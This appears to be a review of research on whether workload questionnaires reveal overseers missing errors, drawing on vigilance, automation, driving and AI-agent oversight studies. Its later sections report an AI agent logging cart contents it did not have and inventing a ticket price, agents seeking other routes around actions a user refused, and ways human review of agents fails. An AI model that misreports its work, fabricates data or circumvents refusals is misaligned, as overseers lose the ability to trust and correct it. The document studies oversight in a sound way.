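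The results look different for individual officers. Oron-Gilad and colleagues checked whether, within each task, the officers who reported more workload shot less accurately. The correlations were between −.14 and −.17, and none was statistically significant. With 62 people, a correlation of −.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.4 to +.1, so a modest link may exist. But an instructor could not have used the scores to pick out the officers who were shooting badly, even though the average scores tracked the difficulty of the paper-target tasks quite well. A company that wants to know which of its overseers is missing errors has the same problem.

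Some subscales predicted accuracy better than the total score did. In the metal task, frustration and the officers' ratings of their own performance together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Oron-Gilad and colleagues think this was because the officers could hear whether each bullet hit the metal. The paper targets gave no such feedback, and in the barrel task only mental demand improved on the prediction from the officers' warm-up accuracy. The researchers tested all six subscales for each task, so some of these links could be due to chance, but the effect of feedback is plausible because people can rate their own performance more accurately if they know how they did.

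The report is unclear about whether the researchers reversed the performance rating before averaging. According to a note, they did, but the overall scores in the text match a plain average of the six listed ratings. Reversing the performance rating would lower the warm-up score to about 39 and leave the four tasks in the same order.

### Ten correlations from larger studies

Matthews and colleagues bring together seven larger samples from Matthews's research with several co-workers. All the tasks required a lot of attention, so people who were more overloaded should have performed worse. The table shows how three NASA-TLX measures correlated with good performance. For "own performance", a high rating means people thought they had done badly. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

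| Task and number of people | What counted as performance | Overall TLX | Own performance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory vigilance task, 36 minutes (187) | Telling signals from non-signals | −.12 | −.37* | .24* |
| Cognitive vigilance task, 36 minutes (101) | Telling signals from non-signals | −.31* | −.45* | .32* |
| Sensory vigilance task, 12 minutes (342) | Telling signals from non-signals | −.01 | −.42* | .23* |
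| Memory and arithmetic under time pressure (112) | Words recalled | −.16 | −.42* | .06 |
| | Correct arithmetic | −.35* | −.42* | .06 |
| Learning to tell things apart, in pairs (121) | Correct answers | −.21* | −.50* | .07 |
| Surveillance with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle (150) | Changes detected | −.23* | −.23* | .01 |
| | Threats identified | −.02 | −.12 | −.01 |
| Simulated driving under fatiguing conditions (173) | Steadiness in lane | .00 | −.02 | .11 |
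| | Speed of response to a hazard | .02 | −.13 | .06 |

Overall workload had the expected negative correlation with performance in only four of the ten cases. The strongest of these correlations was −.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance. In the driving study, where slow reactions to a hazard could have caused a crash, overall workload was unrelated to either measure of performance.

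People's ratings of their own performance did better, with significant correlations in seven of the ten cases. People evidently had some idea of how well they had done, except when driving or looking for threats.

Effort ratings were related to performance only in the vigilance tasks, which involve watching for rare signals and are the closest of these to overseeing an AI system. In those tasks, people who reported more effort were better at telling signals from non-signals, with correlations of .23 to .32. Effort is one of the six parts of the workload score, and higher effort raises the score, so this part rose as performance improved. An overseer's low effort rating might therefore be more worrying than a high one. However, the link is weak, with effort ratings accounting for only 5% to 10% of the variation in performance.

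The 12-minute vigilance task shows how averaging can hide information. Among the 342 participants, those who rated their performance as poor tended to have worse detection (−.42), while those who rated their effort as high tended to have better detection (.23). Both ratings raise the overall workload score, so their opposite correlations partly cancel, and the overall score had almost no correlation with detection. If all six ratings vary by about the same amount, the correlation for the average is proportional to the sum of the six separate correlations. Performance and effort together contribute −.42 + .23 = −.19, so the other four ratings must have contributed about +.19 to bring the total close to zero.

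Two developers can also have the same raw score when one checks carefully and the other doesn't. Suppose both rate mental demand at 70, physical demand at 5, temporal demand at 40 and frustration at 45. One reads every command, and rates effort at 80 and performance at 20, where lower is better. The other skims, suspects that something got through, and rates effort at 40 and performance at 60. Both have a raw score of 43, but anyone who looked at the separate ratings would see the difference.

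These correlations compare different people, and differences in their rating habits may have weakened the correlations. Matthews and colleagues say studies that follow the same person over time may provide better evidence, and they cite a driving study that linked workload to how often people moved the steering wheel. They still consider the agreement disappointing for tasks that so clearly demand attention.

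### What happens when an overseer learns of a miss

People's workload ratings can also rise because they believe they are performing badly. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, Casper had 18 people judge the lengths of lines and told them that they had met their goal, fallen 7% short or fallen 14% short, regardless of how well they had actually done. Their workload ratings rose with each step away from the goal, but their accuracy, reaction times and heartbeat did not follow the same pattern. The increase came from the subscales about the person, while those about the task followed actual performance.

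The raw TLX can show this effect because people rate their own performance and frustration. The developer in the earlier example gave ratings of 70, 5, 40, 20, 60 and 45, for a raw score of 40. If the developer had let three dangerous commands through without noticing, the score would still have been 40.

Now suppose that a colleague points out the three commands before the developer fills in the questionnaire, and the developer rates performance at 80 instead of 20:

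Raw TLX = (70 + 5 + 40 + 80 + 60 + 45) ÷ 6 = 300 ÷ 6 = **50**

The task, the effort and the number of misses are the same in both cases, so the 10-point difference comes entirely from what the developer knows. With the weights from the earlier example, the weighted score would rise from 53 to 61. Learning of the misses would probably also frustrate the developer, and if the frustration rating went from 45 to 75, the raw score would reach 55.

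A 10-point rise is also about as large as the typical error in the difference between one person's two scores, so a developer's score might not stand out even if they knew about serious misses. And the rise would come too late to be a warning, because the developer can't hear about the misses until somebody has found them.

People sometimes sense that they are doing badly without knowing of any particular mistake. The performance ratings in the vigilance studies may partly reflect this, because people can notice their attention drifting. A developer who felt inattentive might rate performance at 40 rather than 20, which would raise the raw score by about 3 points.

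Less effort could easily outweigh that. If the developer had stopped reading the commands, mental demand might drop from 70 to 50 and effort from 60 to 30:

| What happened | Raw TLX |
|---|---|
| The developer reads the commands and doesn't know about the misses | 40 |
| The developer reads the commands and learns of the misses | 50 |
| The developer stops reading and doesn't know about the misses | 32 |
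| The developer stops reading and learns of the misses | 42 |

The ratings are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones. The developer who has stopped checking and doesn't know that anything is wrong has the lowest workload score.

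## What happens when people watch automation for faults?

People who watch for rare faults often find the work very demanding, even though little happens, and they catch fewer faults as time goes on. But reliable automation can make a job feel easier while people become worse at noticing its failures or taking over after them. An overseer who is missing faults could therefore have a high workload score or a low one.

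### Fifty minutes of inspecting parts

Psychologists call the fall in detection during a vigilance task the *vigilance decrement*. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reject psychologists' earlier view that such tasks are dull but easy, and that people miss signals because they have too little stimulation to stay alert.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students play quality inspectors in an electronics factory. A picture of a part flashed for a fifth of a second, 20 times a minute, for 50 minutes. Each part was drawn as a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. Both small dots were 1 centimeter from the large one, except in damaged parts, where one of them was 1.5 centimeters away. One part in 20 was damaged, or about one a minute.

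Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a damaged one, which is closer to what a developer does when approving an agent's commands. Both groups caught fewer damaged parts as the session went on. The decline was steeper among students who pressed for damaged parts, but those who pressed for good parts had a much higher false alarm rate (15.8% compared with 3.0%).

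Sixteen students in each group completed the NASA-TLX at the end. The two averages were almost identical and near the upper end of the scale. Other students sorted playing cards by suit for four minutes. They handled 40 cards a minute but gave scores near the lower end. The inspectors worked more than ten times as long, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison shows that a task can feel demanding when it requires few actions or none.

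The students rated their workload only once, after the session, so the experiment doesn't show whether workload rose as detection fell. Someone who is coping with the task can also give a high score. Grier and colleagues describe an experiment by Grubb and co-workers in which absent-minded people did as well as others on a vigilance task but rated it more mentally demanding, presumably because they had to work harder to keep up.

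### Depleted attention or boredom?

One explanation for the decrement is that watching uses up attention. Inspectors have to compare each part with a remembered standard without rest, so their attention runs low and they get worse at detecting faults. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that this *resource theory* concerns the mental resources people use to control their thinking, not willpower in general.

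The rival explanation is that people get bored and stop paying attention. Robertson and co-workers proposed that repetitive work makes people "mindless", so they respond out of habit, and designed the press-for-good version of the task to encourage this. Grier and colleagues reasoned that if this explanation were right, that version should take less effort and get lower workload scores. Its scores were not lower, and students in both groups worried more about their performance by the end, which is hard to reconcile with mindlessness.

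The scores are weaker evidence against boredom than they look. If their standard deviation was about 17 points, as in Hart and Staveland's experiments, the difference between two groups of 16 people was uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The students might also have tried hard for 20 minutes and then lost focus, and a single rating at the end would not separate the two periods.

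A high score also may not mean depleted attention. Forcing yourself to look at dots for 50 minutes is unpleasant, which could raise the frustration rating. In 2006, Hart, the questionnaire's developer, attributed the extremely high workload of some vigilance tasks to boredom, the explanation that Grier and colleagues were using such scores to rule out. *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX* also notes that the questionnaire does not specify which mental resources a task requires.

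Measures of stress suggest that both explanations may be partly right, since someone can be strained and disengaged at once. After the inspection task, students were more distressed and less engaged than the norm for the stress questionnaire. Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, describes this combination as typical of vigilance tasks. Distress covers tension, unhappiness and low confidence, while engagement covers energy, motivation and concentration.

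NASA-TLX scores track distress more closely than engagement. For the simulated surveillance job with a ground vehicle, Matthews reports that workload scores correlated .61 with distress but only −.17 with engagement. Engagement predicted performance better than workload did, correlating .45 with detecting changes. A workload questionnaire might therefore miss an overseer who has lost interest without getting upset.

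### Steady automation and missed failures

In the inspection task, students themselves looked at the parts, whereas people who oversee automation often watch a system that looks for faults and have to catch whatever it misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a flight simulation in which people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others.

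After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that *complacency*, or not sufficiently checking automation that seems to work, affects performance. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

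That last result seems to conflict with the inspection experiment, where the students' detection declined even though watching was their only task, but the tasks may differ too much to compare. A malfunction that stays on a gauge is probably easier to catch than a half-centimeter shift in a dot that vanishes after a fifth of a second. If so, the difficulty of seeing a fault matters for the first problem and competing work matters for the second.

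People can become complacent without their workload scores falling. Someone who stops checking the automated gauges and concentrates on the tracking task may be working just as hard as before. People rate the job as a whole on the NASA-TLX, so the score may not change when their attention moves from one part of the job to another.

Checking somewhat less is also reasonable when automation is reliable, because other tasks need the effort. But an overseer has to judge reliability from experience, and a system can work for months before it meets a case it can't handle. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

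People don't always rely on automation more as time passes, though. In Wohleber et al. (2019), people supervising several drones came to depend less on the automation in a surveillance task. Wohleber et al. suggest that resource theory may need to allow for changes in strategy when people multitask in a fatiguing job with low workload.

### More automation, and a harder fall

Automation can do a small or large part of a job. A medical system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues used a higher *degree of automation* to mean automation that covers later stages or does more within a stage. Each experiment compared at least two degrees.

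The experiments used very different measures, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by the measured result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
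|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | .51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people less able to do the job when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The workload result was less consistent and narrowly missed statistical significance. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments, rose in two and were unrelated to the amount of automation in four.

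The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses or recommends an action. The correlation was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −.90 comes from six experiments at most, so its exact size means little. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation. Similarly, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots in simulated flying responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when automation did everything.

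Lower workload went with lower awareness most clearly in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the stage of automation and tested people in routine and abnormal situations. Of the 18 experiments, theirs had the largest gain in routine performance, the largest fall in rated workload and the largest loss of awareness.

These results are limited as evidence about missed errors, because doing a job by hand after a breakdown is different from noticing that a plausible output is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues' awareness category combined undetected failures, wrong advice that people followed, and people's answers to questions about the situation, so the meta-analysis has no separate figure for misses. They also ranked conditions by whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations don't show how many points workload fell.

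Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex real workplaces, whose behavior they consider essentially unpredictable. That is a good reason not to use the correlations to forecast a particular team's performance, but the general trade-off remains plausible.

### What happens to drivers

Researchers have studied automated driving more than most kinds of supervision, and some experiments measured both workload and responses to danger. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 32 studies that measured workload with the NASA-TLX or a single scale of mental effort. The average score was 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control (which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead), and 22.7 when the car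 also steered.

Each average comes from a different set of studies, so six simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, which tested all three kinds of driving, give a fairer comparison. Workload scores in those experiments averaged 61 for manual driving, 53 with adaptive cruise control and 15 when steering was automated as well. The large reduction came when drivers no longer had to steer and could look away from the road.

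The review also makes it possible to set workload beside drivers' responses within the same experiment. Damböck, De Waard, Martens and McDowell each led a study that allows this:

| Study | Workload, manual → automated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Damböck | 55 → 33 | Braking for a car that stopped hard took 0.85 seconds in manual driving and 1.60 in automated driving |
| De Waard | 24 → 11 | When another car cut in just ahead, 10 of 20 drivers of the automated car did not brake |
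| Martens | 25 → 18 | Responses to a car leaving a parking space did not differ significantly |
| McDowell | 51 → 40 | Military drivers spotted roadside targets in 7.45 seconds in manual driving and 5.75 in automated driving |

Workload fell in all four studies, but reactions got slower in Damböck's study and faster in McDowell's, so the fall in workload did not predict how well drivers would respond. Damböck measured reaction time from when drivers first looked at the hazard, so the 1.60 seconds leaves out any time they spent looking elsewhere before that.

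McDowell's drivers were ordered to look for targets, and automation left them more attention for the search. In their review, De Winter and colleagues similarly found that drivers of automated cars who were told or motivated to look noticed more of their surroundings than manual drivers did, while those who were doing something else noticed less.

Many drivers do something else if they can. In a test-track study by Llaneras and co-workers, 12 people spent up to two hours in a highly automated car. Ten reached into the back of the car, eight ate, and six texted or emailed. With adaptive cruise control, only one or two of the 12 did these things, though that drive was shorter. In another test-track study, by Omae and co-workers, 8 of 30 people fell asleep, although the researchers had told them the steering might fail and they might have to intervene.

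Whether low workload leads to a crash depends heavily on how early the driver is warned. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed and an alarm sounded two seconds before a curve, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. In another, inattentive drivers warned five or seven seconds ahead avoided a stationary object. An underloaded overseer is therefore less of a risk if the system reliably warns of its own failures in time, which AI systems often don't do.

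### Drivers who are supposed to keep watching

Many newer cars steer and control their speed but require the driver to supervise at all times. This *partially automated driving* resembles human oversight of AI more closely than automation that lets the driver read a book. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total, including 19 studies on real roads. It uses standardized differences, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

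Workload did not differ overall between manual and partially automated driving (difference 0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). But drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a medium-sized difference of 0.51 that measuring workload alone would not have revealed.

The overall workload figure combines questionnaires, bodily signals and reaction times. Questionnaires alone showed a workload reduction of 0.23 under automation, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.49. These ratings are compatible with no effect or with a nearly medium-sized reduction, so I would not read them as showing that supervising a car feels as demanding as driving it.

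The size of the reduction depended on whether drivers had a second task. In the five studies where they had one in both manual and automated driving, they rated automated driving as clearly less demanding (a difference of 0.58). In the 12 studies without one, the difference was only 0.06. Supervising a car may therefore feel about as demanding as driving it unless the driver also has a second task.

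These results look different from those of de Winter and colleagues partly because the earlier review relied mostly on simulators and covered any car that controlled both speed and steering, whether or not the driver had to supervise. Experience may matter too. Vasta and Biondi describe a road study by Stapel and co-workers in which only drivers used to the automation reported less workload with it. A new overseer's score might therefore drop over the first few months even if the system doesn't change.

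The length of a drive also affects the comparison. In an experiment by Saxby and co-workers, manual and automated driving had similar workload ratings after 10 or 30 minutes. After 50 minutes, automated driving had lower ratings because those for manual driving had risen. The inspectors in the vigilance experiment also worked for 50 minutes and gave very high ratings, but they had to judge a part every three seconds, while the drivers using automation could let the car drive itself.

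Psychologists call it *underload* when a job demands too little to hold a person's attention. Vasta and Biondi suggest that underloaded drivers look for other things to do so that their workload returns to a comfortable level. This would make even a moderate score hard to interpret. If a bored driver reads messages on a phone, the extra effort could bring the score back to its earlier level, and it would look healthy because the driver was distracted.

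### Reading a high or low score

The same score can come from good monitoring or bad, but the conditions of the work make some explanations more likely than others:

| Score | What may be happening | When this is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| High | The person has many faults to deal with | The score rises and falls with the number of faults |
| High | Watching for something rare has become a strain | Faults are rare or hard to see, and the score climbs during a long watch |
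| Low | Automation has freed attention, and the person uses it to watch | Monitoring is the main duty, and the automation's reliability varies enough to keep people checking |
| Low | The person has stopped watching | The watch is long, the automation seems steadily reliable, and other tasks compete for attention |

Time on watch is the easiest of these facts to record. A score of 65 after ten busy minutes probably reflects the number of faults, while the same score after an hour with almost no faults suggests strain. A falling score is harder to explain because people also find work easier with practice. For example, the clinicians who read patient monitors gave lower scores in the second half of their tasks.

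Fault frequency determines how many faults an overseer could have missed. Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs, and an overseer reviews 200 outputs a day. The chance of a day with no serious errors is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. On most days, an attentive overseer and an inattentive one would both have nothing to catch, and a low workload score could come from either.

Automation reliability helps show whether a low workload score should cause concern. If a system fails often and its overseer reports little workload, either the failures are easy to spot or the overseer is ignoring them. If the system rarely fails, low workload is normal, but overseers also commonly become complacent.

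Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people who oversee AI may face too much stimulation and too little on the same day, and that the two problems call for almost opposite remedies. A TLX score of 75 in the morning and 15 in the afternoon would average 45, which describes neither period. Removing work from the whole day in response to the morning's score could make the afternoon worse.

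Fault frequency and reliability also can't be measured from the overseer's own reports. An overseer who has stopped checking for faults will report few of them, so the system looks more reliable than it is and a low workload score looks reasonable.

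## What has been measured in people who supervise AI agents and check AI output?

In two experiments published in 2026, people who checked an AI agent's work missed roughly half of the errors. Neither paper reports a workload score. Other recent studies report workload, but they mostly test how well people write or understand code, rather than whether they catch an AI's mistakes. There is therefore very little direct evidence on how demanding the work feels to an overseer who is missing errors.

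### What the work involves

Someone who oversees an AI agent may read its plan before it starts, approve particular steps, follow a log of its actions and review the result. Developers studied in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described a shift from writing code to supervising AI-written code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and co-workers in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

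AI systems that seem equally good can require very different amounts of checking. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. Switching from the second system to the first could therefore raise an overseer's task demand by about a third while hardly affecting accuracy.

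Much of the load people feel comes from reading and remembering. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to run three web tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a browser. The display showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Being responsible for the result adds to the load. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a practitioner who checks AI output line by line said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI."

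Many of Magentic-UI's errors didn't add to this load because nothing on the screen looked wrong. One person who ordered a pizza with side dishes believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. When people asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the section that listed them. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the agent often couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made one up.

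The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In six participants' attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

People also take shortcuts to cope with the amount of reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and co-workers in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but they fail without warning when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

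### A clearer display and the same miss rate

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were right.

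People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart's problem seems real, because people explained their mistakes by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry out one of them badly.

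Answers also took the longest with the specification, averaging 525 seconds compared with about 390 for each of the other displays. On average, people ranked the specification as their favorite and Magentic-UI's original display as their least favorite. But those who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the original first because of its detail.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the original display and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use a browser to check anything, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

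| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they caught one (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when they accepted one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports overall accuracy (73% with the original display and 77% with the new one) but not a miss rate. The counts in the first two rows follow from those percentages and the paper's averages for each kind of answer. In those counts, the miss rate was 46% with both displays, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

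People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new display. They were also slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they caught one. One likely cause is that the display put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent's report was wrong. An overseer could mistake the agent's report on its own work for an independent check.

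These results are uncertain because the study had so few people. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the increase in false confidence only just excludes it. The miss rates are uncertain by almost 20 points either way, so the new display could have helped or harmed detection without the study showing it. Because people could use a browser, many redid the task themselves, which may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

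None of the three studies used the NASA-TLX or any other workload questionnaire. The first used the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. In the second, people estimated how long each task would take to do by hand, and the researchers recorded accuracy, time and preferences. The third measured accuracy, time and confidence. Time is the closest of these to a measure of effort, but someone who spends four minutes on a task could be reading closely or just scrolling.

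Even so, the third study shows how an interface test could mislead a company. People liked how the new display helped them navigate the material, and they caught errors faster with it. If they had also reported less workload, which seems likely, a company looking only at speed and workload would have concluded that oversight had improved.

### Confident developers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer to measuring workload and missed errors together. They had 36 people who knew Python use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a *silent defect*, meaning that it broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the checks. The researchers told everyone beforehand that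 the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up the charges on a gym member's account. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example provided with the task might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. In four of these, they spotted the defect but didn't manage to correct it, so 39 defects (55%) went unnoticed. The paper's step-by-step analysis shows what happened in those 39 tasks:

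- in 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone;
- in 23, the participant made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code;
- in 5, the participant tested for a specific problem, but not the one the code had;
- in 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect and did not recognize it.

So in 33 of the 39 tasks, people did some extra checking and still missed the defect. Checking takes effort, but an effort rating would not show whether the person tested the right thing. This failure differs from clicking "approve" without reading, and could easily come with a moderate or high workload score.

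The participants completed the NASA-TLX after every task, so the experiment was close to ideal for this question. But the paper gives no NASA-TLX scores, either for the three kinds of task or for caught and missed defects. It reports two other ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

People rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they had left the defect in place. Halfway through the session, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

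The other rating, how thoroughly people had checked the agent's suggestions, was more informative. It averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The rating was less useful for comparing different people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests. This fits the evidence that workload ratings are also more informative when researchers compare ratings from the same person.

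However, people rated their thoroughness at the end of each task, when those who had found a defect knew they had found one. That would give them a good reason to call themselves thorough. Tasks in which people fixed the defect also lasted longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for the others, but fixing a defect itself takes time. Neither the ratings nor the times necessarily show that an overseer could have recognized poor checking before the miss.

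Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and the results for eye movements were inconsistent. People were not typing 62% of the time when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the pauses reflect reading and thinking. If so, software that judges attentiveness by how much someone types would rate people as less attentive when they fixed defects than when they missed them.

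The miss rate depended heavily on the defect, and also on the programmer's skill. People fixed the refund error 75% of the time, but fixed an error that merged back-to-back gym classes only 8% of the time. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A workload score may not reveal such gaps in knowledge.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one success is enough to restore an overseer's trust.

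### Workload ratings without miss rates

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reported the raw TLX and a second measure of workload. Twenty computer science students read short Java programs with and without help from Google's Gemini chatbot, then answered questions about the code without the chatbot. For the second measure, students pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every three to five seconds throughout. Slower responses indicated a higher workload.

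The students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, but their raw TLX scores did not change significantly. Their quiz scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. They were also 6.9% slower during the quizzes that followed AI-assisted reading, even though the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice how much mental effort it took to use the AI.

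That may be right, but the two measures also covered different things. Students gave their TLX ratings after the quiz, which was the same in both conditions and may have dominated their memory of the task. The button measured competition for attention, which may well increase when someone reads code on one screen and a chatbot's explanation on another. As Yeh and Wickens argued, people are poor at noticing that competition.

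An unchanged average may also hide opposite changes. Most of the students checked the AI's explanation against the code, which adds work, but about a quarter largely read the explanation instead of the code they were supposed to understand, which saves work. If ratings rose in the first group and fell in the second, the average might stay the same.

Other programming studies found that AI changed workload, or changed what the ratings could predict:

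- In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), people had lower raw TLX scores when they used either code suggestions or a chatbot than when they worked without AI. Those who combined the two had scores similar to working without AI. Only the chatbot increased the number of tasks they completed.
- In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginners tried to understand code written by AI. Those who understood less tended to rate the task as more mentally demanding and themselves as less successful.
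- In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), programmers who reported high physical demand performed worse when coding alone, but not when coding with AI. None of the other five ratings showed a significant difference of this kind.

The beginners' results are the most encouraging for using workload as a warning, because they concern individuals rather than averages. But the beginners, like the clinicians who read patient monitors, knew they had questions to answer. The biometrics result is hard to interpret because physical demand matters little in programming and the researchers tested every rating.

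Workload may also fall at first and build up later. According to a published summary, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, gave 60 people three Python tasks with different kinds of AI help or none. AI help lowered workload, saved time and made the code more correct. The researchers also calculated a "verification load" from signs of checking and repair, such as failed runs, pauses and window switches, which partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. A single workload score taken early in a shift could therefore make an assistant seem less tiring to use than it is.

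The table sets the studies with clear figures side by side:

| Study | People | Workload measure | Workload result | Performance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | None | None | 46% of wrong answers missed with either display |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | NASA-TLX after each task | No scores in the paper | 61% of silent defects left unfixed, 55% unnoticed |
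| White and colleagues | 20 | Raw TLX | No significant change with AI | Same quiz scores; no miss rate |
| *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* | 32 | Some NASA-TLX items, rated 1 to 7 | Mental demand averaged 3.9 | Lower understanding went with higher mental demand |

No row in the table has both a full workload score and a miss rate. Data that pair workload with performance are scarce for people who check AI output, and most come from short programming tasks. The Tsinghua experiment with unmanned vehicles is one of the nearest substitutes. A more transparent display lowered workload and raised accuracy in that experiment, but its accuracy figure was not a miss rate.

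### When approval becomes a habit

The approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code covers only one company's product, and rates may differ for other developers' agents. It also excludes people who have turned the prompts off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped judging each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, or it could mean they notice only obvious problems.

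Some people turn approval prompts off because they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

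These reports can't provide a miss rate, because people rarely report automatic approvals that do no harm. They do show that even a well-meaning overseer's approval can mean very little.

Approving becomes a habit partly because it saves time. A developer who gets 200 prompts in a day would need 67 minutes to spend 20 seconds on each, but just over three minutes to spend one second on each. Nearly all the commands are safe, so on most days the result is the same either way. Refusing a command can also create more work, because agents look for another way to do what the user has refused, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

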